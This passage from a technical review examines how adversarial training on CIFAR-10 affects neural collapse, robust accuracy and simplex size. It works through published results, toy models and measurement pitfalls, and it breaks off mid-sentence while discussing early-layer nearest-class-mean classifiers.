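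As collapse sets in, robustness rises during standard training but tends to decline on test images during adversarial training. A series of TRADES networks with increasing $\beta$ would start with standard training, which gives a collapsed and fragile network, and end at $\beta = 6$ with a robust network that has no simplex. Across that series, more collapse would go with less robustness because $\beta$ changes both. A correlation between collapse and robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless all the networks were trained with the same loss.

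## Changing the radius in training and in evaluation

Networks trained with different losses differ in many ways besides their collapse, so changing only the radius gives a simpler comparison. Su and colleagues did this in two experiments on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In one, they varied the evaluation radius for networks with standard training. In the other, they adversarially trained several networks, each at a different radius, and attacked all of them at 8/255. They published both results as curves, with almost no numbers in the text, so it is hard to tell how large the effects are, though their directions are clear.

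### Stronger attacks on a standard network

Su and colleagues evaluated networks from standard training at attack radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and every measure of collapse moved further from zero as the radius grew. The researchers kept the PGD step at a quarter of the radius. With the usual step of 2 levels (2/255), an attack of radius 2/255 could only lower each colour value by 2 levels, leave it unchanged or raise it by 2 levels, so it would be cruder than the attack at 8/255.

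Even 2/255 is a large radius for a standard network, though. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) looked for the shortest perturbation that would change the label of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For a standard network, the median Euclidean length was 0.08, or about 20/255. In the linear approximation, an $\ell_\infty$ attack that spreads its change over all 3,072 colour values could change the label by shifting each value only about half a brightness level (0.5/255). At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, the network's accuracy was zero.

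If Su and colleagues' networks were similar, they misclassified most images at the smallest radius tested and nearly all images at 4/255. The change in the measures between 4/255 and 8/255 would then have to come from where the features move after crossing the decision boundary, because few predictions would be left to change. Adding radii of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 would show how the simplex begins to break up.

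### One attack on networks trained at different radii

Su and colleagues trained networks at radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 and measured collapse in each on images attacked at 8/255. Networks trained at larger radii showed more collapse. Su and colleagues take this to show that adversarial training makes the simplex more robust as the training radius grows.

That is a reasonable description of what happens at 8/255, but the comparison favors the network trained at that radius, because the one trained at 2/255 is tested on perturbations four times as large as any in its training. Such a mismatch lowers accuracy considerably even on CIFAR-10, where the drop is less sharp than on MNIST. A network that Ding and colleagues trained at 4/255 classified 66.3% of test images correctly under attacks of that size, but only 33.5% at 8/255.

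A network trained at 2/255 could therefore have a perfect simplex, shared by clean images and by images attacked at 2/255, and still look uncollapsed in this experiment. The measured trend may reflect only how far from each image the simplex holds, not how regular it is where it holds.

### What changed labels do to the measures

Measures of collapse on attacked images also partly restate robust accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, with all features of one class at +1 and all features of the other at −1. An attack moves a share $p$ of each class exactly onto the other class's point. Grouped by true label, the class that started at +1 now has the mean

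$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-1) = 1-2p ,$$

and the variance around that mean is $1-(1-2p)^2 = 4p(1-p)$. The other class is a mirror image, so the global mean stays at zero and the between-class variance is $(1-2p)^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{4p(1-p)}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

Each feature in this example always sits exactly on a class point, so the features never scatter in the ordinary sense. Yet NC1 rises from 0 to 0.56 when a tenth of the images change sides and to 3 when a quarter do. It grows without limit as $p$, the fraction that change sides, approaches one half, then falls back to 0 when every image is wrong.

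A similar calculation works for ten classes in a simplex. If the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class mean is multiplied by $s = 1 - 10p/9$, which reverses its direction when $s$ is negative. The trace that Su and colleagues use is then $9(1-s^2)/s^2$. The table also gives two other measures for the two-class example, calculated from the attacked images' own means.

| Share of images moved, $p$ | Two classes, NC1 | Two classes, weights out of line (NC3) | Two classes, nearest-mean mismatch (NC4) | Ten classes, NC1 |
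|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | unbounded | undefined | undefined | 37 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.8 | 100% | 315 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 100% | 720 |

An NC1 of 3 can therefore correspond to a robust accuracy of 75% or 25%. The other two measures distinguish these cases, because the two class means swap places once more than half the images have moved, while the final-layer weights do not change. With ten classes and errors spread evenly across the other classes, the threshold is 90% of the images, which is the error rate of random guessing.

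The formula accounts for much of the effect one would expect from changing the training radius. Ding and colleagues trained networks at 4/255 and 8/255, which had test accuracies of 33.5% and 46.5% when attacked at 8/255. If every error moved an image's features all the way to another class mean, with the errors spread evenly among the other classes, those accuracies alone would give NC1 traces of 123 and 46. The network trained at 8/255 would appear far more collapsed, even though both networks had equally tight clusters. Su and colleagues measured training images, on which the accuracies are different, but the same arithmetic applies.

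So an NC1 curve for attacked images should be shown with the accuracy curve. As with the angles between clean and attacked class means, one could also calculate the trace from the changed labels alone and compare it with the measured trace. Any difference between the two gives information about geometry that isn't in the accuracy.

### A grid of training and evaluation radii

Separating the effects of the training and evaluation radii would require measuring every network at every radius. Radii of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 (in units of 1/255) give 25 combinations, where a training radius of zero is standard training and an evaluation radius of zero is clean images. The experiments of Su and colleagues cover nine of these: the standard network at four evaluation radii, the four adversarially trained networks at an evaluation radius of 8/255, and the network trained at 8/255 when evaluated on clean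 images.

Measuring the missing combinations would allow comparisons that those nine do not. Clean images are the most useful for comparing training radii, because a network that fits all its clean training images has no changed labels to distort the measures. If collapse on clean images were the same in all five networks, the training radius would have no effect on the regularity of the simplex. Attacking each network at its own training radius would show whether clean and attacked images share a simplex at 2/255 as they do at 8/255. Increasing the attack radius beyond the training radius would then show how quickly that simplex breaks up.

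This would take little computation if the trained networks still exist. A ten-round attack takes ten gradient computations per image, so the twenty combinations with an attack would take 200 per image. Adversarially training a single network for 400 epochs takes about 4,400 per image, since each epoch uses ten for the attack and one for the update.

### Clean and robust accuracy at larger training radii

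Ding and colleagues have already measured accuracy on a grid of this kind. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radii from 4/255 to 32/255 and attacked each network at the same range of radii. They counted a test image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under ten PGD attacks of 100 steps each, from random starting points, and under another 310 perturbations computed on other networks. The table gives part of their results.

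| Training radius | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 90.4% | 66.3% | 33.5% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| 12/255 | 77.9% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 32.1% | 18.7% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| 20/255 | 61.1% | 51.7% | 43.1% | 33.7% | 24.6% |
| 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

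Clean accuracy falls with every increase in the training radius. Robust accuracy first rises and then falls, and in each column the best training radius is larger than the evaluation radius. Against attacks of 8/255, for example, training at 12/255 gives slightly higher robust accuracy than training at 8/255. Some of these differences are too small to trust because only one network was trained per setting.

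At an evaluation radius of 8/255, attacks lower the accuracy of the network trained at 4/255 by about 57 points. This drop shrinks to 39, 30, 23 and 18 points as the training radius rises to 20/255, but clean accuracy also falls. Robust accuracy peaks at a training radius of 12/255 because beyond that point the loss in clean accuracy is larger than the reduction in the drop.

Accuracy is of little use for comparing networks once it is close to zero for all of them. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) therefore uses a measure called sparsity, which is higher when successful perturbations are rarer. In ResNet18s, sparsity declined much more slowly than accuracy as the $\ell_2$ evaluation radius grew. Adversarially trained networks also had higher sparsity than standard ones at radii far beyond the one used in training, where both had almost zero accuracy.

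Training at a radius of 24/255 failed, and the network did hardly better than guessing. Ding and colleagues explain this through the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. When the training radius is no larger than an image's margin, lowering the worst loss within that radius increases a lower bound on the margin. When the radius is larger, lowering that loss increases only an upper bound, so the margin need not grow. This suggests starting with a small radius. When they raised the radius steadily from zero over the first 50 epochs, a network trained at 24/255 reached 58.4% accuracy on clean images and 41.1% against attacks of radius 8/255.

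They also tracked the margins of 500 training images while training a network at a large $\ell_2$ radius of 2.5. By the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, while some had margins well above 2.5. Training had enlarged the margins of easy images more than necessary but left those of hard images close to zero.

This limits the trend that Su and colleagues found, because a network that misclassifies over a third of its training images under a slight attack cannot gather them at the right class means. Collapse on attacked images therefore can't keep increasing with the training radius. Their networks could still fit every attacked training image at the largest training radius, 8/255. Between 2/255 and 8/255, collapse and robust test accuracy probably both increase with the training radius, so they appear related whether or not one affects the other. Robust accuracy against attacks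 of radius 8/255 peaks near a training radius of 12/255. Extending the experiment to 12/255, 16/255 and 20/255 would also show whether collapse keeps increasing after robust accuracy starts to fall.

### Small increases above 8/255

Gowal and colleagues tried much smaller changes in their comparison with TRADES, training the same wide ResNet at 1.1 and 1.2 times the evaluation radius of 8/255.

| Training radius | CIFAR-10 only, clean / robust | With 500,000 extra images, clean / robust |
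|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.9% / 50.8% | 90.9% / 58.4% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.1% / 51.7% | 90.2% / 58.7% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.6% / 51.8% | 89.4% / 58.8% |

Without extra images, the larger radius added one point of robust accuracy. The figures for 8/255 are averages over ten runs, which varied by about 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real. With extra images, the gain was only 0.4 points, which could be chance. The networks trained at larger radii also had a slight advantage, because Gowal and colleagues trained two for each setting and kept the one that did better on validation images. Gowal and colleagues saw no similar improvement for TRADES, perhaps because its loss already balances clean against robust accuracy.

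*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) calculates the best training radius exactly for a simplified classification problem. There too, it generally differs from the evaluation radius, and the difference depends on the norm and on the amount of training data relative to the number of input dimensions. In some cases, adversarial training even improves accuracy on clean data. These results don't give a simple rule for image networks, where 8/255 is the usual training radius mainly because it is the usual evaluation radius.

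### When any increase lowers robust accuracy

In Ding and colleagues' grid, every network that trained successfully was far more robust than the standard network. But *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves that in some settings robust accuracy falls steadily as the training radius rises from zero.

Clarysse and colleagues study a linear model in which one input coordinate carries the whole signal. It is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other. The other coordinates are Gaussian noise, and there are fewer training examples than coordinates. The attacker may change only the signal coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so the true class always remains recognisable. They call this kind of attack "directed" because it targets the information that identifies the class.

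Training on such attacks is equivalent to moving every training point closer to the true boundary by the training radius $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and then fitting the classifier with the widest margin. As the signal shrinks, the noise coordinates become relatively more useful for separating the few training points. The classifier's weight on the signal is proportional to $r-2\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$, while its weight on the noise is proportional to $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin that the noise alone would provide. With noise of variance 1 and an evaluation radius of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{te}}$, the error rate under attack is

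$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}})(r/2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{te}})}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $z$. Take 1,000 coordinates, 50 training examples and $r = 12$, for which $\gamma$ is typically about 4.4. Against attacks of radius 4.5, standard training has an error rate of about 2%. Training at a radius of 4.5, exactly matched to the attack, raises it to about 30%.

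Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in images. They pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds and let the attacker darken or brighten only the bird. Adversarial training made a pretrained ResNet50 less robust than standard training did when there were fewer than about 200 training images, and more robust when there were enough. When the attack applied motion blur to the bird, adversarial training reduced robustness with 20 images and increased it with 50. The pattern was the same for attacks that cover a 2-by-2 patch of a CIFAR-10 image with a black square. In the bird experiments with 20 images, a larger training radius made the network change its answer less often under attack, but its clean error rose by more, so it became less robust overall.

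These results don't conflict with those of Ding and Gowal and their colleagues, who trained on at least 45,000 images and used ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which don't necessarily target the features that identify the class. The mechanism is similar past the peak in the CIFAR-10 grid, where clean errors also increase faster than the damage from attacks falls. With few examples and directed attacks, robust accuracy can start to fall as soon as the radius rises above zero.

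As in the linear network of Gao and colleagues, perfect collapse on the training set is possible here whether the classifier relies on the signal or the noise.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, and the network that reached it classified 93.6% of clean images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 networks listed for this radius on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Their average robust accuracy was 53.4%, and the newest network was from 2024.

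Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, set this record by modifying a network after training. Before each activation function, they replaced values close to a channel's average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised the robust accuracy of the previous leader from 73.71% to 75.28%. The averages are taken over images of all classes, so the method doesn't pull features towards their class means as NC1 would. The replaced values also pass no gradient, which could make gradient-based attacks fail more often without an equal gain in actual robustness.

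Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with the TRADES loss on 300 million different images from generative models. It reached a robust accuracy of 74% by training alone, which Brau and colleagues still named as the state of the art in October 2026. Both the loss and the data make neural collapse unlikely. TRADES produced no simplex in Su and colleagues' experiments, and a network that is seldom trained on the same image twice has little opportunity to fit its training images perfectly. Its accuracy on attacked training images is therefore probably not far above its test accuracy. In the ten-class formula, a robust accuracy of 74% by itself gives an NC1 trace of about 9.

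Robustness at this radius still comes with lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each network with a standard one of the same or a similar architecture and found that clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. For $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 0.5 (about 128/255), which allow smaller changes, the average drop was 3.5 points and the average robust accuracy was 76.4%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on datasets that varied in size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the 74% network needed. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed the remaining images so much that their original labels no longer fitted, even though it had moved no colour value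 by more than 8 levels. If a network agreed with people on all of these images and its apparent errors were spread evenly, grouping by the original labels would still give an NC1 trace of about 2.4. Some of the scatter measured at 8/255 would then come from labels that are no longer right.

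## Simplex compression: class means draw together as the training radius grows

Adversarial training may change the size of the simplex as well as its regularity. Cao and colleagues, at Wuhan University, reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025 that the simplex shrinks under adversarial training, and shrinks more as the radius grows. In the abstract, they describe this "simplex compression" across a wide range of models and datasets and mention a theoretical framework to explain it, but they give no numbers and don't define size. The definition matters because shortening the class means can rearrange the features or just rescale them uniformly.

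### Size and shape

NC2 does not fix the common length $r$ of the class means, so a simplex of half the size also satisfies it. When NC2 holds for ten classes, the class means are $1.49r$ apart and the trace of $\Sigma_B$ is $r^2$. The average length, the distance between means and the square root of the trace are therefore equally good measures of a regular simplex's size.

Most measures of collapse ignore the size of the simplex. A simplex could shrink to half its size because all features halve, or because the class means halve while the scatter around them stays the same. The table compares these two cases.

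| Measure | All features halve | Only the class means halve |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of class means | halves | halves |
| Scatter within classes (NC1 trace) | unchanged | four times as high |
| Unequal angles | unchanged | unchanged |
| Unequal lengths, relative to the average | unchanged | unchanged |
| Unequal lengths, raw standard deviation | halves | halves |
| Weights out of line (NC3) | unchanged | unchanged |

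The raw standard deviation is the only collapse measure that falls in both cases, which would wrongly suggest more collapse. If Su and colleagues plotted the raw standard deviation, publishing the relative one as well would let readers calculate the size of the simplex, because the raw value divided by the relative value is the average length. For example, a raw value of 0.41 and a relative value of 0.082 give an average length of 5.

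Length alone still doesn't tell a change of units from a rearrangement. The average squared length of the features splits exactly into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Ave}\lVert h\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_G\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W .$$

The mean squared length of the features is the sum of three parts: the part common to all images, the separation between classes and the scatter within classes. Suppose these are 100, 90 and 10. Each class mean then lies √90, or about 9.5, from the global mean. If all features halve in length, the parts become 25, 22.5 and 2.5, and this distance shrinks to 4.7. If the parts become 160, 30 and 10 instead, the distance shrinks to 5.5, although the mean squared length of the features is unchanged. The separation between classes makes up 45% of the total both at the start and after the halving, but only 15% in the last case. This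 share would be a more informative measure of compression than the distance, because it doesn't change when all features are rescaled.

### Smaller and more collapsed at once

Su and colleagues found more collapse in networks trained at larger radii. This is consistent with a shrinking simplex, because the scatter within classes can shrink by a larger factor than the distances between class means. With ten classes, class means at distance $r$ from their center, and scatter of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the nine directions that the means span, the NC1 trace is $81\sigma^2/r^2$. If a larger training radius halves $r$ from 10 to 5 and lowers $\sigma^2$ on attacked images from 4 to 0.25, the trace falls from 3.24 to 0.81, which indicates more collapse.

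Whether the simplex shrinks or grows with the training radius may also depend on whether the class means are computed from clean or attacked images. Su and colleagues attacked all their networks at 8/255. A network trained at a small radius misclassifies more images under this attack, and misclassified images shorten the class mean of their true label. If such a network has clean class means of length 10, and the attack moves half of its images to other class means, spread evenly, its attacked class means have length 4.4. A network trained at 8/255 might have clean class means of length 6 and keep almost all of that length under attack. From the first network to the second, the length would then fall from 10 to 6 on clean images but rise from 4.4 to about 6 on attacked ones.

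Measuring the simplex's size on clean training images and on images attacked at each network's own training radius would show how much the attack still pulls the class means together after training.

### A two-point illustration

A larger radius doesn't necessarily pull the clean class means together, even though the attack moves images of different classes towards one another. A toy example shows this, but it doesn't model any experiment by Cao and colleagues.

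There are two training points, $x=+1$ and $x=-1$, with opposite labels. The network has a single weight $w\ge 0$, and its feature $wx$ is also its score. The clean class means are $+w$ and $-w$, which is the two-class version of a simplex, with size $w$. An attacker with radius $\epsilon$ moves each point towards zero, so the right label leads by a robust margin of only $w(1-\epsilon)$. Adversarial training with the logistic loss and a penalty on the weight minimises

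$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-w(1-\epsilon)}\right) + 0.005\,w^2 .$$

| Training radius $\epsilon$ | Size of clean simplex, $w$ | Robust margin, $w(1-\epsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 4.59 | 2.29 |
| 0.76 | 5.28 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 4.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 2.35 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the training radius grows, the clean simplex first expands by more than half and then shrinks to zero. At moderate radii, the attack raises the loss, and a larger weight $w$ recovers some of the lost margin. Close to radius 1, increasing $w$ adds almost nothing to the margin but raises the penalty as much as before, so the simplex shrinks.

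The robust margin, which is also the size of the attacked simplex, falls throughout. Write $m$ for this margin. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$(1-\epsilon)^2 = 0.01\,m\,(1+e^{m}).$$

The right side increases with $m$, so $m$ must fall whenever $\epsilon$ rises. In this example, one line of algebra is enough to prove that the attacked class means draw together, but whether the clean class means also do so depends on the settings.

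One of those settings is the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of $0.1w^2$ instead of $0.005w^2$, the clean simplex shrinks from the start, going from 1.18 at radius 0 to 0.96 at radius 0.5. At small radii, the simplex switches from growing to shrinking once the penalty exceeds about $0.085w^2$.

Without a penalty, training time also matters, because the best weight is infinite for every radius below 1 and $w$ keeps growing for as long as training continues. Here training starts from $w=0$, and time is the number of small gradient steps times their size. After 10 units, the weight is 2.18 with standard training and 1.88 at a training radius of 0.5, which is compression. After 100 units, it is 4.57 with standard training and 6.26 at radius 0.5, which is expansion.

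A theorem about clean class means therefore needs either assumptions that rule out this kind of growth or a different measure of size. Repeating the radius sweep with weaker weight decay would show whether the compression persists.

### Why free features cannot represent an attack

The usual theory of neural collapse can't supply such a theorem, because it leaves out the images. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a model that treats the features of the training images as variables that training can set directly. The reasoning is that a very large network can give its training images almost any features, so one may as well drop the network and study what the loss does to the features. With $C$ classes and $N$ images in each, the free variables are a matrix $H$ with $CN$ feature vectors as its columns, the final weights $W$ and the biases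 $b$. Mixon and colleagues chose the squared error,

$$\tfrac12\left\lVert WH + b\mathbf{1}^\top - Y\right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where each column of $Y$ has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

They ran gradient descent on a small case, with three classes, three examples per class and 15 numbers per feature vector. It approached a collapsed solution, and came closer to one when the starting values were nearer to zero. Their analysis partly explains why. Near zero, gradient descent amplifies the solutions in which every feature vector is a fixed multiple of its class's weight vector and the weight vectors sum to zero. Once training is on such a path it stays there, and every nonzero squared singular value $s$ of $W$ obeys

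$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\left(\sqrt N - s\right).$$

Each of these values grows until it levels off at $\sqrt N$. If there are $C-1$ of them, the weight vectors form a simplex because the values are equal.

This limit also fixes the size. The class means end up with length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-1/C}{\sqrt N}} ,$$

which is 0.113 for the 5,000 images per class in CIFAR-10 and would be 0.201 with 500 images per class. A smaller simplex can thus result from nothing more than a larger training set.

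The formula contains no radius, and the model can't represent one because it defines features only for the training images. Even an image with one pixel changed by one brightness level has no features. Adding a free feature vector for every attacked image wouldn't give the radius any effect, because training could make that vector equal to the clean one whether the radius was 1/255 or 100/255.

One could instead let the attacker shift the features directly, by up to a distance $\rho$. This simplifies the mathematics but can wrongly predict that the class means move apart as the radius grows. Take two classes with features $+r$ and $-r$, a final weight $v$, and a penalty of $0.005(r^2+v^2)$. The robust margin is $v(r-\rho)$. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, the best $r$ rises from 2.14 to 2.88, because longer features make a fixed shift less harmful. In a real network, enlarging all the features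 also enlarges the shift caused by a given change in pixels, so this advantage disappears. A theory of compression therefore has to describe how changes in pixels become changes in features.

Newer theory accounts for the network that produces the features. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) notes that training dynamics with free features differ from those of an actual network. It proves, for a specific architecture, that points with a small loss and a small gradient satisfy NC1, and that training can reach such points when the classes are well separated. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies shallow networks on orthogonally separable data, in which examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of different classes do not. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and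 Transformers* (2025) studies deep architectures that people use in practice.

A theory that includes an actual network can describe how the attack radius affects an image's features. A proof of NC1 establishes only that clusters are tight, so it leaves the size of the simplex open. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) is closer to the question of size because it considers a threshold in feature length, along with depth, activation function and regularisation. If collapse does depend on such a threshold, a training radius that changes feature length could also change when the features collapse.

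The attack is another obstacle. In the two-point example, the worst perturbation is obvious. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) explains that earlier analyses of linear classifiers could also write the worst perturbation as a formula, but that no such formula is available for its nonlinear network. Without one, the theory can't state in advance how the training points will move. Cao and colleagues' framework must handle this somehow, and the explanation covers only networks that satisfy the framework's assumptions.

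### Whether a smaller simplex signals robustness

By the margin formula, robustness depends on $r/L$, the ratio of the simplex's size to the network's sensitivity. In the two-point example, the boundary is at $x=0$ for every positive $w$, so all these classifiers, including the one from standard training, withstand any attack with a radius below 1. The simplex's size varies from 2.35 to 5.28 across the table's nonzero rows, but robustness doesn't change, because $L$ equals $w$ and the ratio is always 1.

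In a ten-class network, adversarial training could raise or lower the ratio. Class means of length 10 with $L=50$ guarantee an $\ell_2$ radius of 38/255. If adversarial training halves their length, the guaranteed radius rises to 190/255 if $L$ drops to 5, but falls to 19/255 if $L$ stays at 50.

However, there is reason to expect compression and robustness to occur together, because the lower bound that the training data place on $L$ also limits the size of the simplex. If two images from different classes are a distance $D$ apart, $r$ can be at most $LD/1.49$. With images 5 apart and $L=1$, the class means can't be longer than 3.4. A network that becomes robust by lowering its sensitivity far enough must therefore shrink its simplex. The converse doesn't hold, because a small simplex places no upper limit on $L$. On this argument, compression would be a side effect of one way of becoming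 robust.

A direct test would divide the size of the simplex by the distance that an attack moves the features, which gives a ratio that doesn't depend on units. If the ratio rises with the training radius while the simplex shrinks, sensitivity has fallen faster than size. If it stays constant, the compression is only a change of scale. A higher ratio wouldn't guarantee robustness, because a short movement straight towards a boundary does more harm than a long one along it, but the ratio would be more informative than size alone.

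The feature compression that Gao and colleagues blame for adversarial fragility doesn't depend on the length of the class means, so it can increase while simplex compression decreases.

### Radii that are too large

In the two-point example, compression is complete at radius 1. The classes are 2 apart, so an attacker can move both training points to zero, where no classifier can tell them apart. At larger radii, the attacker can move each point across the boundary to the other's side, and any positive weight raises the loss. The best network has $w=0$, so it gives both labels a probability of 50% for every input, and both class means lie at zero.

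With more than two classes, the simplex would usually lose its shape before shrinking to zero, because some classes are closer together than others. Suppose an attack makes cats and dogs indistinguishable but leaves ships recognisable, and the three class means lie at 0, 0 and 3 on a line. After centring, they are at −1, −1 and 2. The cat and dog means point the same way, whereas in a simplex they would be 120 degrees apart. The simplex could shrink evenly to zero only if all pairs of classes became indistinguishable at the same radius.

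The usual radii are far from this limit. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* assumes a radius much smaller than the distance between classes, and notes that this matches what others have measured on real data. But fitting every attacked training point can become impossible well before the average images of two classes meet. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* studies a linear classifier on two overlapping Gaussian clouds and finds a sharp threshold in the number of training points per input dimension. Some linear classifier can almost certainly get every training point right under attack below this threshold, and almost certainly none can above it. A larger radius can only lower the threshold, since a classifier that withstands a strong attack also withstands a weaker one.

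Neural networks can fail even when a robust solution exists. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained fully connected networks on synthetic data with two classes and 20 coordinates. The classes occupy alternating bands in each coordinate, with five bands in half of the coordinates and seven in the others. A classifier that uses all coordinates could withstand $\ell_2$ attacks of radius up to about 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that uses only the simpler, five-band coordinates.

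Networks with 200 units per layer scored 100% on both clean and attacked data at training radii up to 0.1. From 0.2 upwards, they scored no better than 50%, which is what a constant classifier would get. With 1,000 units per layer, training succeeded up to 0.25 and failed from 0.3. Going to 2,000 units didn't help. Both failures began at less than half the radius at which the classes would start to overlap, so overlap can't explain them, and Shah and colleagues attribute them to the optimisation.

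They also found that the successful networks relied only on the five-band coordinates. Shuffling these between examples reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the seven-band coordinates had no effect. In the wider networks, training therefore broke down at the radius where the simpler five-band coordinates stopped being sufficient. This suggests that the radius limit depends on the features a network learns as well as on the distances in the data. Since Shah and colleagues report accuracy and not class means, the failed networks may still have kept some separation between the two classes.

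Adversarial training can work at a large radius if the simple features have wide gaps. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. They adversarially trained three convolutional architectures at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Robust accuracy at that radius was between 98.1% and 99.1%, compared with at most 0.1% after standard training.

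A sudden drop in simplex size at a large radius may therefore come from a failed training run, like the one Ding and colleagues had at 24/255. Plotting clean accuracy next to simplex size would make such runs easy to recognise. Repeating them with a gradually increasing radius could show how large the simplex is when training succeeds.

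## Nearest-class-mean classifiers built from earlier layers

An attack on a standard network moves the features just before the final layer from one class mean to another, but it changes features in earlier layers much less. Su and colleagues found that a classifier made from an early layer's class means still labels about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the full network labels almost none correctly. Whether this result shows that the early layers are robust depends on which classifier the attack was designed to fool.

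### Collapse at every layer

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured collapse at inner layers in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*. They froze trained networks, passed all the training images through them, and flattened each layer's output into a vector. Here $h^{(j)}(x)$ denotes the features of image $x$ after layer $j$, and $\mu_c^{(j)}$ denotes their average over the training images of class $c$. NC1, NC2 and NC4 can then be computed as they are for the last layer. NC3 has no direct equivalent, because an inner layer has no weight vector for each class.

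The same averages also define a classifier:

$$\hat y_j(x) = \arg\min_c \big\lVert h^{(j)}(x) - \mu_c^{(j)} \big\rVert .$$

A nearest-class-mean classifier built from an earlier layer needs no further training. After the first group of blocks in a ResNet18, for example, it consists of ten stored class means of 65,536 numbers each, and it assigns a new image to the class with the closest mean. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, compared the predictions of such classifiers with those of the full network. The two disagreed less at deeper layers, on both training and test images.

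He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a simple rule for how collapse builds up. Let $D_l$ be the NC1 trace after layer $l$, and $D_0$ its value for the raw images. Late in training, every layer multiplies the trace by about the same factor:

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0 .$$

In a 20-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, $\rho$ was 0.818. The trace therefore halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its starting value after 19 layers. In Parker and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the scatter shrank mostly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept improving with depth.

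Su and colleagues measured their fully trained networks at five points in the ResNet18 and eight in the VGG11. On clean images, the trace fell steadily with depth, much as He and Su had found, but it fell more slowly in adversarially trained networks. Both kinds of network start from the same clean images, so a slower decline over the same number of layers leaves more scatter at the end. For example, cutting the trace to a tenth at each of five stages would shrink it 100,000-fold, while cutting it to three tenths at each stage would shrink it only about 400-fold.

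### Attacked images in the early layers

In the early layers of standard networks, attacked images were as collapsed as clean ones. A difference appeared only in later layers. Su and colleagues conclude that the early layers do not distinguish clean images from attacked ones.

The collapse measures alone don't support so strong a conclusion, because images of the same class are still widely scattered in early layers, and a small shift barely changes the total scatter. If the shift caused by the attack is uncorrelated with the existing scatter and has a tenth of its standard deviation, the variance within classes rises by only 1%.

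The accuracy of the early-layer classifiers is more direct evidence. They classified about 40% of attacked images correctly in both the training set and the test set, compared with 10% for guessing. The corresponding classifiers from adversarially trained networks were less accurate, when each classifier was tested on attacks against its own network. Experiments on CIFAR-100 led to the same conclusions.

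Su and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Taken literally, the comparison would mean that the early layers of a standard network are more robust than those of an adversarially trained network, a result they call peculiar.

### Why the 40% is an upper bound

PGD computed the perturbations to raise the loss of the full network, without using the early-layer classifier at all. Call that classifier $g$, and let $\delta_i$ be the perturbation that PGD found for image $x_i$. The robust accuracy of $g$ counts an image only if $g$ is right under every perturbation within the radius, so

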